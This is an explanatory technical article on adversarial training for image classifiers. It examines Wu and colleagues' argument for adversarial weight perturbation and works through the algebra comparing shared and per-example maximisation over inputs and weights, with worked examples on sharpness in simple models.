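# Example-wise and model-wise worst cases in adversarial training

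## Adversarial training and the argument for perturbing weights

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, harder to fool by training it on images altered slightly to make it do worse. The method gives real protection, but much less on new images than on the training images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, linked this gap to the fact that the method guards only against changes to images. They argued that training should also guard against small changes to the model's parameters, which can affect its results on every image, whereas altering an image affects only the result on that image.

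### Loss, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function $f_w$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its weights $w$ are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. The loss $\ell(f_w(x), y)$ measures how badly the model does on an input whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

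The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number that could change. The gradient with respect to the weights shows which way to move each weight to lower the loss, and ordinary training makes many such small moves. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every move would take too long, so the training program draws a small random set of examples, called a batch, averages their losses, updates the weights and draws another batch.

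Attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker holds the weights fixed and moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The result is an adversarial example, an input that looks almost the same as the original but that the model gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even a very simple model is vulnerable. Their logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights, told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, the error rate rose to 99%.

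### The training objective

Write $d_i$ for the shift that an attacker adds to input $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ for the largest shift allowed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, which for a dataset of $n$ examples is

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|d_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_w(x_i + d_i),\, y_i).$$

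For each example, adversarial training finds the allowed shift in the input that gives the highest loss, then chooses weights that make the average of these highest losses small. In most experiments the limit on the shift applies to each pixel value separately. For small colour images it is usually 8/255, so a value on the scale from 0 to 255 may move by at most 8.

No formula gives the inner maximum for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random shift within the limit. It then moves every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, cuts back anything that has gone beyond $\epsilon$, and repeats:

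$$d_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(d_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_w(x_i + d_i), y_i)\big),$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the cutting back. Ten steps of 2/255 are typical. The training program then updates the weights as usual, with the shifted inputs in place of the originals.

To test whether PGD gets close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but as they acknowledged, it cannot exclude a rare, isolated shift with a far higher loss.

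### Robust overfitting and the generalization gap

Longer training seldom makes an ordinary deep learning model worse on new data, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it does in adversarial training. They trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the error rate under attack on test images. The error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after epoch 100 (the hundredth pass through the training set), when they first cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. By the end of training the error had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images had kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. It appeared on all four of their datasets, most severely on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the error under attack rose from 62.7% at best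 to 85.5% at the end.

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent robust overfitting. None of the standard remedies, such as penalties on large weights or extra variation in the training images, clearly beat simply stopping training early. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method that researchers had considered a substantial advance. Researchers still study robust overfitting, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) defines it as Rice and her co-authors did.

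The robust generalization gap is accuracy under attack on the training data minus accuracy under attack on the test data. In the extreme example that opens Wu and colleagues' case, a network trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images, a gap of 41 points. They put the corresponding gap in ordinary training at under 10 points.

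Those figures are now out of date. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the public leaderboard RobustBench classifies 75.28% of test images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The gaps have also shrunk. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight recent methods on CIFAR-10 and measured gaps of 2.86 to 10.36 points, with Wu's method at 6.90. Comparing these gaps with the earlier 41 points makes the newer methods look somewhat better than they are. None of the eight is plain adversarial training, and Luo's runs ended 20 epochs after the first cut in the learning rate, while Wu's continued for 100 epochs after it. Robust overfitting sets in after that cut, so it had less time to develop in Luo's runs. On ImageNet, the same eight methods still left gaps of 8.72 to 19.72 points.

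A small gap is useful only if accuracy on the training data stays high, because the gap can also narrow when that accuracy falls. When Wu and colleagues stopped training early, around epoch 100, the gap was small partly because the network classified only about 60% of attacked training images correctly.

### Loss landscapes and sharpness

The loss depends on both the inputs and the weights. The input loss landscape is how the loss changes as an input moves and the weights stay fixed. The weight loss landscape is how the average loss changes as the weights move. Let $\ell_i(w)$ be the loss on example $i$, which is the loss on $x_i$ itself in ordinary training and the maximum over $d_i$ from the objective above in adversarial training. Computing the adversarial loss therefore requires a new attack each time the weights change.

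Now let $v$ be a shift added to the weights, of size at most $r$. Sharpness is the most that such a shift can raise the average loss $L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(w)$:

$$\max_{\|v\| \le r} L(w+v) - L(w).$$

Flatness is low sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, a training method based on sharpness. Before each update, SAM moves the weights towards higher loss and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original weights, without perturbing the inputs at any step.

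Sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but a shift of fixed size $r$ then matters less in the first layer and more in the second. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the size of $v$ in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights.

Foret and his co-authors also noticed that the shift need not be common to the whole dataset. They ran SAM on several processors at once, each of which computed its own $v$ from its own slice of the batch. This suggested a second measure, m-sharpness. Divide the data into groups $B$ of $m$ examples, let each group have its own worst shift $v_B$, and average over the groups:

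$$\frac{m}{n}\sum_{B} \; \max_{\|v_B\| \le r} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in B} \big[\ell_i(w + v_B) - \ell_i(w)\big].$$

When $m = n$, all examples in the dataset share one $v$, and the formula reduces to ordinary sharpness. When $m = 1$, each example has its own $v_i$. Shared weight maximisation uses one $v$ to raise the average loss of a group, while per-example weight maximisation uses a separate $v_i$ to raise each example's own loss and then averages the losses.

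Papers in this literature sometimes use the same letter for different quantities, which can mislead readers who compare them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, use $\delta$ for a shift to the weights, while Mądry uses it for a shift to the input. Wu's paper uses $\rho$ for the adversarial loss, and Foret's uses it for the limit on the weight shift.

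| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | the model's weights | $\theta$ in Mądry and colleagues and Rice and colleagues |
| $d_i$ | shift added to input $x_i$ | $\delta$ in the same two papers |
| $\epsilon$ | limit on the size of $d_i$ | in Foret and colleagues, the weight shift itself |
| $v$ | shift added to the weights | $\delta$ in Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| $r$ | limit on the size of $v$ | $\rho$ in the SAM papers; $\gamma$, relative to each layer's weights, in Wu and colleagues |
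| $m$ | number of examples that share one $v$ | the batch size in Wu and colleagues |

### The argument for perturbing weights

Wu and colleagues make their case in a single paragraph, which comes apart into five steps.

1. Adversarial training flattens the input loss landscape, because it lowers the loss at the worst shift near each training input.
2. The attacker chooses each of those shifts for one example. The result is an example-wise "local" worst case, which takes no account of the overall effect on many examples.
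3. The weights influence the loss on every example.
4. Some small change to the weights therefore produces a model-wise "global" worst case, the highest adversarial loss over many examples, and input shifts do not address it.
5. Training the model to keep its loss low under that change should flatten the weight loss landscape, and a flatter landscape should narrow the robust generalization gap.

The objective that follows puts a second maximisation around the first:

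$$\min_w \; \max_{\|v\| \le r} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|d_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f_{w+v}(x_i + d_i),\, y_i).$$

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is a method for training on the model-wise worst case. The idea is still in use. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which is about fine-tuning models that handle both images and text, describes AWP as a second adversary in parameter space.

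Wu's "local" and "global" don't have their usual meanings in optimisation, where a local maximum is the highest point in its neighbourhood and the global maximum is the highest point anywhere. Wu's "global" means over many examples, and the search for $v$ stays in a small region around the current weights. In their larger CIFAR-10 networks, the limit was 0.005, so the shift to each layer was at most half a percent of the size of that layer's weights. The formula averages over the whole dataset, but in practice the training program computes $v$ from one batch.

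An attacker who considers all the images together cannot find a worse set of input shifts than one who attacks each image separately, although the word "local" could suggest otherwise. Each $d_i$ appears in only one term of the average, so maximizing every term also maximizes the average. Any danger that adversarial training overlooks must therefore lie in the weights.

Going from the example-wise worst case to the model-wise one moves the perturbation from inputs to weights and also replaces one perturbation per example with one shared by many. Either change can be made without the other. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes experiments in which 1, 8 or 64 images share a single input perturbation, as a defence against perturbations that fool a model on many images. Per-example weight maximisation perturbs the weights without any sharing.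 So if AWP works, that does not by itself show which of the two changes is responsible.

### Four claims to test

Step 4 assumes that training on perturbed inputs does not control weight sharpness. Wu and his co-authors never quite say this, but if such training already kept the weight landscape flat, perturbing the weights would add little. There is some reason to doubt the assumption. In a linear classifier, the worst input shift lowers the score for the correct label by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against that shift already penalizes large weights. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) also cites 2021 measurements by Stutz and colleagues in which robust models had lower curvature in weight space. However, Wu's own plots support the assumption, since they show the weight landscape growing sharper as adversarial training continues past its best epoch.

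The argument also depends on one shared $v$ raising the loss on many examples, but the definition guarantees only that the average loss rises. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few examples with very large losses could account for most of the increase while the losses on the rest barely change or even fall. Whether this happens in trained networks is an empirical question.

A correlation between a flatter weight landscape and a narrower gap would not show that flattening the landscape narrows the gap, since both could result from how closely the network has fitted its training data. A narrower gap also would not guarantee better accuracy under attack. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the size of the weight perturbation in stages and found that large perturbations lowered the best robust accuracy. They concluded that robustness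 to weight changes and robustness to input changes "are not mutually beneficial", and that AWP helps mainly because it suppresses robust overfitting.

Finally, the argument requires that sharing $v$ across examples matters. Wu perturbs the weights because every example depends on them, so using a separate $v_i$ for each example should lose the benefit. *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (2025) suggests the opposite for ordinary training, without input attacks. It reports that SAM works better the fewer examples share a perturbation, and that a single perturbation for the whole dataset brings little or no improvement. But this bears on Wu's argument only if shared and per-example weight maximisation are different problems. Wu and his co-authors address this in one sentence, arguing that $v$ must maximise the loss of the whole batch and not of each example,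 so the maximisations over $v$ and over the inputs are "not exchangeable".

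## Whether shared and per-example maximisation are equivalent: the algebra

The two kinds of maximisation are equivalent for shifts to the inputs but generally not for shifts to the weights. The highest average loss from one shared weight shift is at most the average of the highest losses from separate shifts for each example. The two are equal only when a single shift maximises the loss on every example. These results follow from a few lines of algebra and hold for any model and any loss. Experiments can only measure how large the difference is and whether it matters for training.

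### Input shifts

No set of input shifts can push the average loss above the average of the separate maxima. An attacker reaches that bound by picking the worst shift for every example, since each $d_i$ enters only one term:

$$\max_{d_1,\dots,d_n}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_w(x_i+d_i),y_i)\;=\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{d_i}\ell(f_w(x_i+d_i),y_i).$$

Researchers write the objective of adversarial training in two equivalent ways. Mądry and colleagues put the maximum inside the average, while Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, put it outside and maximise over the whole set of perturbed images at once.

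The equivalence also holds for PGD, the attack that researchers actually run. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of a gradient. The gradient of the average loss with respect to $d_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s own loss divided by $n$, and dividing by $n$ doesn't change the sign. So PGD on the average loss of a batch takes exactly the same steps as separate PGD attacks from the same starting points, and any shortfall from the true maximum is the same in both cases.

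This proof assumes that each input shift affects only one example's loss. Batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, can break that condition. During training, it rescales the values inside the network by subtracting their mean over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose that three images produce the values 0, 0 and 3 at some point in the network. Batch normalization turns these into −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. If an attacker alters the third image so that its value becomes −3, the first two normalized values change to +0.71, although those images are unchanged. During training, an attack on the whole batch could therefore find a higher average loss than an attack that raises each image's own loss and ignores the effect on the others.

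The exception disappears at test time, when batch normalization uses stored averages instead of the current batch. Group normalization avoids the problem because it computes its mean and standard deviation within a single example. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used it for their sharpness measurements because m-sharpness differed greatly between the two modes of batch normalization.

### Weight shifts

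A shift $v$ to the weights enters every term of the average. For any shared $v$ of size at most $r$, the loss $\ell_i(w+v)$ is no higher than the worst loss that a separate search could find for example $i$, because that search could have picked the same $v$. Averaging over the examples and then taking the worst $v$ gives

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w+v)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|v_i\|\le r}\ell_i(w+v_i).$$

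The argument so far is the same as for inputs. However, an attacker on the inputs could always reach the bound, whereas a shared $v$ reaches it only if it is the worst shift for every example. Suppose the two sides are equal. Then, at the worst shared $v$, the average loss equals the average of the individual maxima. No loss can exceed its own maximum, so each must equal it, or the average would be lower. Conversely, if some $v$ maximises every example's loss, it reaches the bound.

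The inequality is the same in adversarial training, where $\ell_i$ is already the highest loss over input shifts. It also holds for sharpness, because we only subtract the current average loss from both sides. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) states it in this form.

Even in a model as simple as a linear classifier with two classes, shared and per-example maximisation are exactly equal only in the special case where one shift is the worst for every example. Let the label $y_i$ be +1 or −1 and let the loss fall as $y_i\, w\cdot x_i$ rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion solve the per-example problem exactly for this model. The worst shift $v_i$ points directly against $y_i x_i$ and lowers $y_i\, w\cdot x_i$ by $r\|x_i\|$. One $v$ can do this for every example only if all the vectors $y_i x_i$ point the same way, and two images of the same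 class break that condition if they differ in anything but overall brightness.

The gap can be large, but if the loss is never negative, the average of the individual maxima is at most $n$ times the shared maximum. Suppose the worst shift for the example with the highest individual maximum is applied to all $n$ examples. The average loss is then at least $1/n$ of that maximum, even if the loss on every other example drops to zero. The shared maximum is at least as large as this average loss, and the average of the individual maxima cannot exceed the highest of them, so the bound follows. Sharpness has no such limit, because the shared rise in loss can be close to zero while every individual rise is substantial.

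### Sharpness and group size

The same argument orders the group sizes $m$ between one shift per example and one shift for the whole dataset. If a group of $2m$ examples with worst shift $v$ is split into two halves, we can use $v$ for both, which leaves the average rise in loss unchanged, or replace it in either half with a shift that raises that half's loss more. Splitting groups therefore never lowers average sharpness.

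*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* gives this argument for shifts to the inputs, and specifies that each larger group must be the union of two smaller ones. Without that condition, the ordering can fail. For example, four of eight examples might have losses that rise when the weights move in one direction and fall when they move in the opposite direction, while the other four do the reverse by the same amount. If each pair contains one example of each kind, the rises and falls cancel, and sharpness at $m=2$ is zero. If each group of four contains only one kind, sharpness at $m=4$ is positive. The choice of groups alone makes sharpness higher at $m=4$ than at $m=2$.

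Averaging over all possible groups of each size removes the dependence on that choice. Let $S(B)$ be the sharpness of a group $B$ of $m+1$ examples, and leave out each member in turn. Every member is missing from exactly one of the resulting subsets, so for any fixed $v$, the average rise over the subsets equals the average rise over $B$. Each subset can then choose its own worst $v$, which gives

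$$S(B)\;\le\;\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i\in B}S(B\setminus\{i\}).$$

Removing a random member from a random group $B$ of size $m+1$ leaves a random group of size $m$. So average sharpness cannot rise at any step as $m$ goes from 1 to $n$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define their m-SAM objective over all groups of size $m$, so this ordering applies to it directly. Foret and colleagues instead divide the data into separate groups. The ordering then holds if the groups are nested, and it holds on average if the divisions are random.

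The ordering also applies to AWP, which computes $v$ on a batch instead of the whole dataset. With random batches, the average of the batch maxima is at least as high as the maximum for the whole dataset. If AWP found each maximum exactly, it would train against a weight perturbation at least as strong as the one its objective describes. SAM on several processors maximises over even smaller groups, because $m$ is then the number of examples per processor, as *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* points out. For a batch of 1,024 examples spread over eight processors, $m$ is 128.

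The ordering compares different values of $m$ at the same weights and the same $r$, so it cannot rank networks trained with different values of $m$, which end up with different weights. It is also guaranteed only for exact maxima. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the sharpness found with 100 steps of gradient ascent to that found with the single step that SAM normally uses. The single step found less sharpness, and the shortfall tended to grow with $m$, reaching a factor of about ten at $m=1024$ for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. One-step estimates can therefore exaggerate how quickly sharpness falls as groups get larger.

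### Two numerical cases

When $r$ is very small and the gradients are not zero, the loss changes almost along a straight line. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the weights, a shift $v$ raises that loss by about $g_i\cdot v$. The worst shift then points along the gradient, which is the approximation that Foret and colleagues use to derive SAM's perturbation, and the rise is $r$ times the gradient's length. For a shared shift the relevant gradient is the average one. The inequality becomes

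$$r\,\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{r}{n}\sum_i\|g_i\|,$$

which is the triangle inequality: vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when added. With two examples, gradients of length 1 and $r=0.1$, the average rises in loss are as follows.

| Directions of the two gradients | One shared $v$ | A separate $v_i$ for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.1 | 0.1 |
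| At right angles | 0.071 | 0.1 |
| Opposed | 0 | 0.1 |

When the gradients are at right angles, the shared shift points halfway between them and raises each loss by 0.071. When they are opposed, any shift that raises one loss lowers the other equally. The separate shifts raise the losses by the same amount in both cases, because each depends only on its own example. The gap can be wider in larger groups. With 128 gradients of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the shared shift raises each loss by only about 0.009, roughly an eleventh of the per-example value.

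The two sides can nearly match even when the shared shift does not harm many examples. If the gradients stay at right angles but one is ten times as long as the other, the shared maximum is about 0.50 and the per-example average is 0.55. The shared shift therefore achieves 91% of the per-example average, but it raises the first loss by 0.995 and the second by only 0.01.

At a minimum of every example's loss, the gradients are zero, so the straight-line approximation predicts no rise and the actual rise depends on curvature. Suppose the model has two weights, which a shift $v=(a,b)$ moves away from the minimum, and the losses on two examples are $2a^2$ and $b^2$. Let $r=1$, so $a^2+b^2\le 1$.

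- For a shared shift, the average loss is $a^2+\tfrac{1}{2}b^2$. Moving only the first weight makes it as high as possible, and the maximum is 1.
- With separate shifts, the first example's loss reaches 2 at $a=1$ and the second's reaches 1 at $b=1$, so the average is 1.5.

The shared worst case again raises only one example's loss. The first loss rises to 2 and the second stays at zero, so the average is 1. Shifting both weights equally would raise the losses to 1 and 0.5, but their average would be only 0.75, so that shift is not the worst case.

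These two numbers correspond to standard measures of curvature. The Hessian $H$ of a loss is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all the eigenvalues. For the average loss in this case,

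$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so the largest eigenvalue is 2 and the trace is 3. Half of each gives 1 and 1.5, the shared and per-example maxima.

Wen, Ma and Li (2022) prove this correspondence in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* for general models that output a single number and fit every training example exactly. Near such a minimum, shared sharpness is approximately $r^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $H$, and average per-example sharpness is approximately $r^2/2$ times its trace. To first order, the model's output on each example depends on movement in a single direction in weight space, so the loss on that example curves only in that direction. Each example's Hessian therefore has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals its trace, and the average of these traces is the trace of the average Hessian, $H$.

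The trace result does not apply unchanged to adversarially trained image classifiers. They output a probability for each of several classes, so one example's loss can curve in several directions. Cross-entropy also approaches zero without reaching it, so there is no exact minimum of the kind the proof requires. A weaker result holds for smooth losses at a common minimum, where average per-example sharpness, divided by $r^2/2$, lies between the largest eigenvalue of $H$ and its trace. In this setting, shared and per-example sharpness are equal exactly when all the examples' Hessians share a direction of greatest curvature. Wen and colleagues use two quadratic losses without such a common direction to show why their analysis for single examples fails for larger batches. Their results on which minima training tends to reach under each objective depend on the same distinction between eigenvalue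 and trace.

### The remark that the maximisations are "not exchangeable"

Wu and colleagues call the maximisations over weights and inputs "not exchangeable". Taken literally, this is wrong. Order matters when a minimum meets a maximum, as in the outer problem of choosing $w$, but two maxima always commute. The highest value in a table is the same whether one searches row by row or column by column. Writing $\ell_i(v,d_i)$ for the loss on example $i$ after both shifts,

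$$\begin{aligned}
\max_v\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_{d_i}\ell_i(v,d_i)
&=\max_v\;\max_{d_1,\dots,d_n}\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ell_i(v,d_i)\\
&=\max_{d_1,\dots,d_n}\;\max_v\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ell_i(v,d_i)\\
&\le\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_{d_i}\max_{v_i}\ell_i(v_i,d_i).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the result that maxima over inputs can move in or out of the average. The second swaps the two maxima, which changes nothing. Only the last line changes the problem, because it moves the maximum over $v$ inside the average, giving each example its own weight shift.

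Wu and his co-authors presumably meant to rule out that last step. The conclusion they need, that shared and per-example weight maximisation are different problems, is correct. But the problems differ because an average comes between the two maxima, not because one maximum is over weights and the other over inputs.

Order also matters in practice. AWP's default procedure attacks the inputs on the unperturbed model, takes one step in $v$ using those attacked inputs, and then updates the weights. It does not attack the inputs again after changing $v$. Perturbing the weights first, using clean images, and then attacking the inputs would generally give a different pair of shifts. The results differ because both procedures approximate the same joint maximum but stop early.

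### Inputs or weights, separate or shared

Two independent choices define a perturbation: what it changes, and how many examples share it. Together they give four combinations.

| | A separate shift for each example | One shift for many examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Adversarial training | Universal perturbations and universal adversarial training |
| **Weights** | Per-example weight maximisation ($m=1$) | AWP and SAM with $m>1$ |

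In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single small shift that changes a classifier's label on most natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current shift doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further shift that does, then cuts the total back to the allowed size. Using 10,000 ImageNet training images and a limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, they found shifts that changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the validation images, which were not used to compute the shifts. The percentage depended on which of six networks they attacked. For one network, a shift computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, still changed more than 30% of the labels.

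Sharing does weaken the attack. Shafahi and colleagues note that separate shifts of size 2 often considerably damage ordinary ImageNet classifiers, whereas researchers usually allow universal shifts a size of 10. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* describes the examples as pulling the shared shift in different directions, as conflicting gradients do in the first numerical case. It also suggests a reason specific to images. A shift made for one image can erase features of that image, such as the edges of a windowsill, while a universal shift has to add patterns because the features it would need to erase differ from image to image.

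Universal adversarial training defends against such attacks by choosing weights that keep the average loss low under the worst shared input shift. Shafahi and colleagues maintain one shift throughout training and adjust it a little with every batch instead of searching for a new one each time. They compared the resulting CIFAR-10 network with one they trained on separate PGD attacks, using a limit of 8 for both. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

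| Training | No attack | Universal attack | Separate PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Universal adversarial training | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |

The pattern within each row fits the inequality, which implies that the worst separate shifts do at least as much damage as the worst shared one when error is the loss. The inequality also explains why protection carries over in only one direction. Training against separate shifts lowers an upper bound on the damage from a shared shift, and the PGD-trained network loses only about one point to the universal attack. There is no such guarantee in the other direction, and accuracy drops from 91.8% to 17.2% when a network trained against a shared shift faces separate ones. The universally trained network is still more accurate under universal attack, because it starts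 from higher accuracy on clean images.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations* found a similar asymmetry on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which the model labels every pixel. An attacker tried to make the model output one particular false scene. For a model with standard adversarial training, this took a shift of at most 11 when the attacker could tailor it to each image, and at most 62.5 when one shift had to work for all images. For a model trained with shared shifts, the tailored attack took at most 5.9 and the shared attack at most 111.7. The two models had matched clean performance, but shared training used shifts of size 30 and standard training used shifts of size 8, so sharing alone may not account for the whole difference.

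With an unbounded loss such as cross-entropy, a universal attack could reach a high average loss by raising the loss on a single image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss on each image, and their attack on one ImageNet network succeeded more often with a cap than without. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* sets its cap at the loss for a probability of 20% on the correct label, so the attack gains nothing by pushing that probability lower. Wu's objective for $v$ has no cap. Adding one would make sense if the shared weight perturbation is supposed to represent harm to many examples.

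The four combinations also show which experiments would separate the effect of perturbing weights from the effect of sharing. One experiment would test sharing alone by keeping AWP's input attack and replacing the shared $v$ with a separate $v_i$ for each example. Another would test weight perturbation without sharing by comparing this per-example version with plain adversarial training.

Such an experiment should also choose $r$ separately for each group size. At the same $r$, separate shifts are at least as strong as a shared one, so a difference in results could come from strength alone. In the first numerical case, where the gradients are at right angles, a shared shift needs an $r$ of 0.141 to raise the average loss as much as separate shifts do at 0.1. When the gradients are opposed, no $r$ is large enough for a shared shift to do this, to first order.

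## Proofs in simple models: what input perturbations do to weight sharpness

Wu's argument assumes that adversarial training alone does not keep the weight loss landscape flat. Models small enough to solve by hand show that it does not guarantee flatness. Two sets of weights can be equally robust to input shifts and still differ greatly in sharpness. Stronger input attacks can make the landscape sharper or flatter, depending on how one measures the size of a weight shift.

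### A model with two weights

Suppose we train the model $f(x)=abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$, on a single example, $x=1$ with target 1, using the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. An input shift $d$ changes the output from $ab$ to $ab(1+d)$. The worst loss over all allowed shifts therefore depends on the weights only through the product $ab$, so the adversarial training objective has the same value at $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$.

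The curvature in the weights does depend on which pair training finds. At any minimum, where $ab=1$, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its only nonzero eigenvalue is $a^2+b^2$. That is 2 for $(1,1)$ and 100.01 for $(10,0.1)$. A weight shift of size 0.1 can raise the loss from zero to about 0.011 at the first pair. At the second it can raise the loss to about 0.5, because adding 0.1 to $b$ doubles the output. The adversarial loss shows the same pattern: a very small weight shift can raise it about seven times as much at $(10,0.1)$ as at $(1,1)$.

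With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant on any loss that depends only on $ab$. The adversarial loss depends only on $ab$, so training doesn't correct the imbalance by itself.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved a general version for networks built from rectifiers, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Rescaling two consecutive layers can turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. Rescaling can also inflate sharpness measured within a fixed radius. Once a layer's weight vector has been shrunk to the length of the radius, a perturbation within that radius can set the whole layer to zero, which makes the model's output constant. In the two-weight model, subtracting 0.1 from $b$ does this at $(10,0.1)$.

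The difference disappears when the limit on the shift is proportional to the size of each layer. If $a$ and $b$ may each change by at most 10%, the worst output is 1.21 and the worst loss is about 0.022 for both pairs. The example rules out fixed-radius sharpness as a measure of what adversarial training misses, but it does not reveal a weakness that AWP repairs, because AWP already uses a proportional limit. Proportional limits also have a limitation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that a definition of sharpness can be unaffected by rescaling between layers while classification losses remain sensitive to the overall scale of the weights.

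### Three adversaries against a linear classifier

The two-class linear classifier from the algebra above, with labels +1 and −1, shows what each kind of perturbation penalizes. The margin of example $i$ is $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$, which is positive when the classifier is right. The perturbation limits here are L2 limits, which bound the Euclidean length of a shift instead of the change to each pixel.

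An input adversary lowers the margin most by moving $x_i$ in the direction of $-y_i w$, which reduces it by $\epsilon\|w\|$. An adversary with a separate weight shift for each example can reduce it by $r\|x_i\|$, the formula from Andriushchenko and Flammarion used above. An adversary with one shared $v$ generally cannot achieve that reduction on every example at once. Let $s_i$ be the rate at which the loss on example $i$ falls as its margin rises, and let $u$ be the unit vector in the direction of $\sum_i s_i y_i x_i$. For small $r$, the worst shared shift is $-ru$.

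| Adversary | Fall in the margin of example $i$ |
|---|---|
| Input shift $d_i$ | $\epsilon\|w\|$ |
| Separate weight shift $v_i$ | $r\|x_i\|$ |
| Shared weight shift $v$ | about $r\,u\cdot(y_i x_i)$ |

Suppose that $y_1x_1=(2,0)$, $y_2x_2=(0,1)$ and $w=(1,2)$, so both margins are 2, and that input and weight perturbations are each limited to size 0.1. The input adversary lowers each margin by about 0.22. Separate weight shifts for each example lower the margins by 0.20 and 0.10, and a shared shift lowers them by about 0.18 and 0.04. If training doubles $w$, both margins rise to 4 and the reduction from the input adversary doubles, but the reductions from both weight adversaries stay the same.

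A model can therefore defend against a weight adversary of fixed radius by growing its weights, but to defend against an input adversary, it has to turn $w$ towards a direction that gives larger margins for the same $\|w\|$. The input penalty is also identical for every example, so it does not depend on how the examples are arranged.

The per-example weight penalty depends only on the data, not on $w$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that all global minimisers of the training loss are equally sharp when $m=1$, so this sharpness cannot indicate which of them will generalize best. This conclusion requires the minimisers to give the same margins. They do with the logistic loss, but not necessarily with the hinge loss, which is zero for every margin of at least 1. With the hinge loss, a minimiser with margins of exactly 1 is sharper than one with margins of 2.

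Training can influence the shared penalty by changing the values of $s_i$, which determine which examples count most in $u$. The penalty is small when the contributions to $u$ from examples with steep losses point in different directions. For some examples the "fall" can be negative, so the worst shared shift increases their margins.

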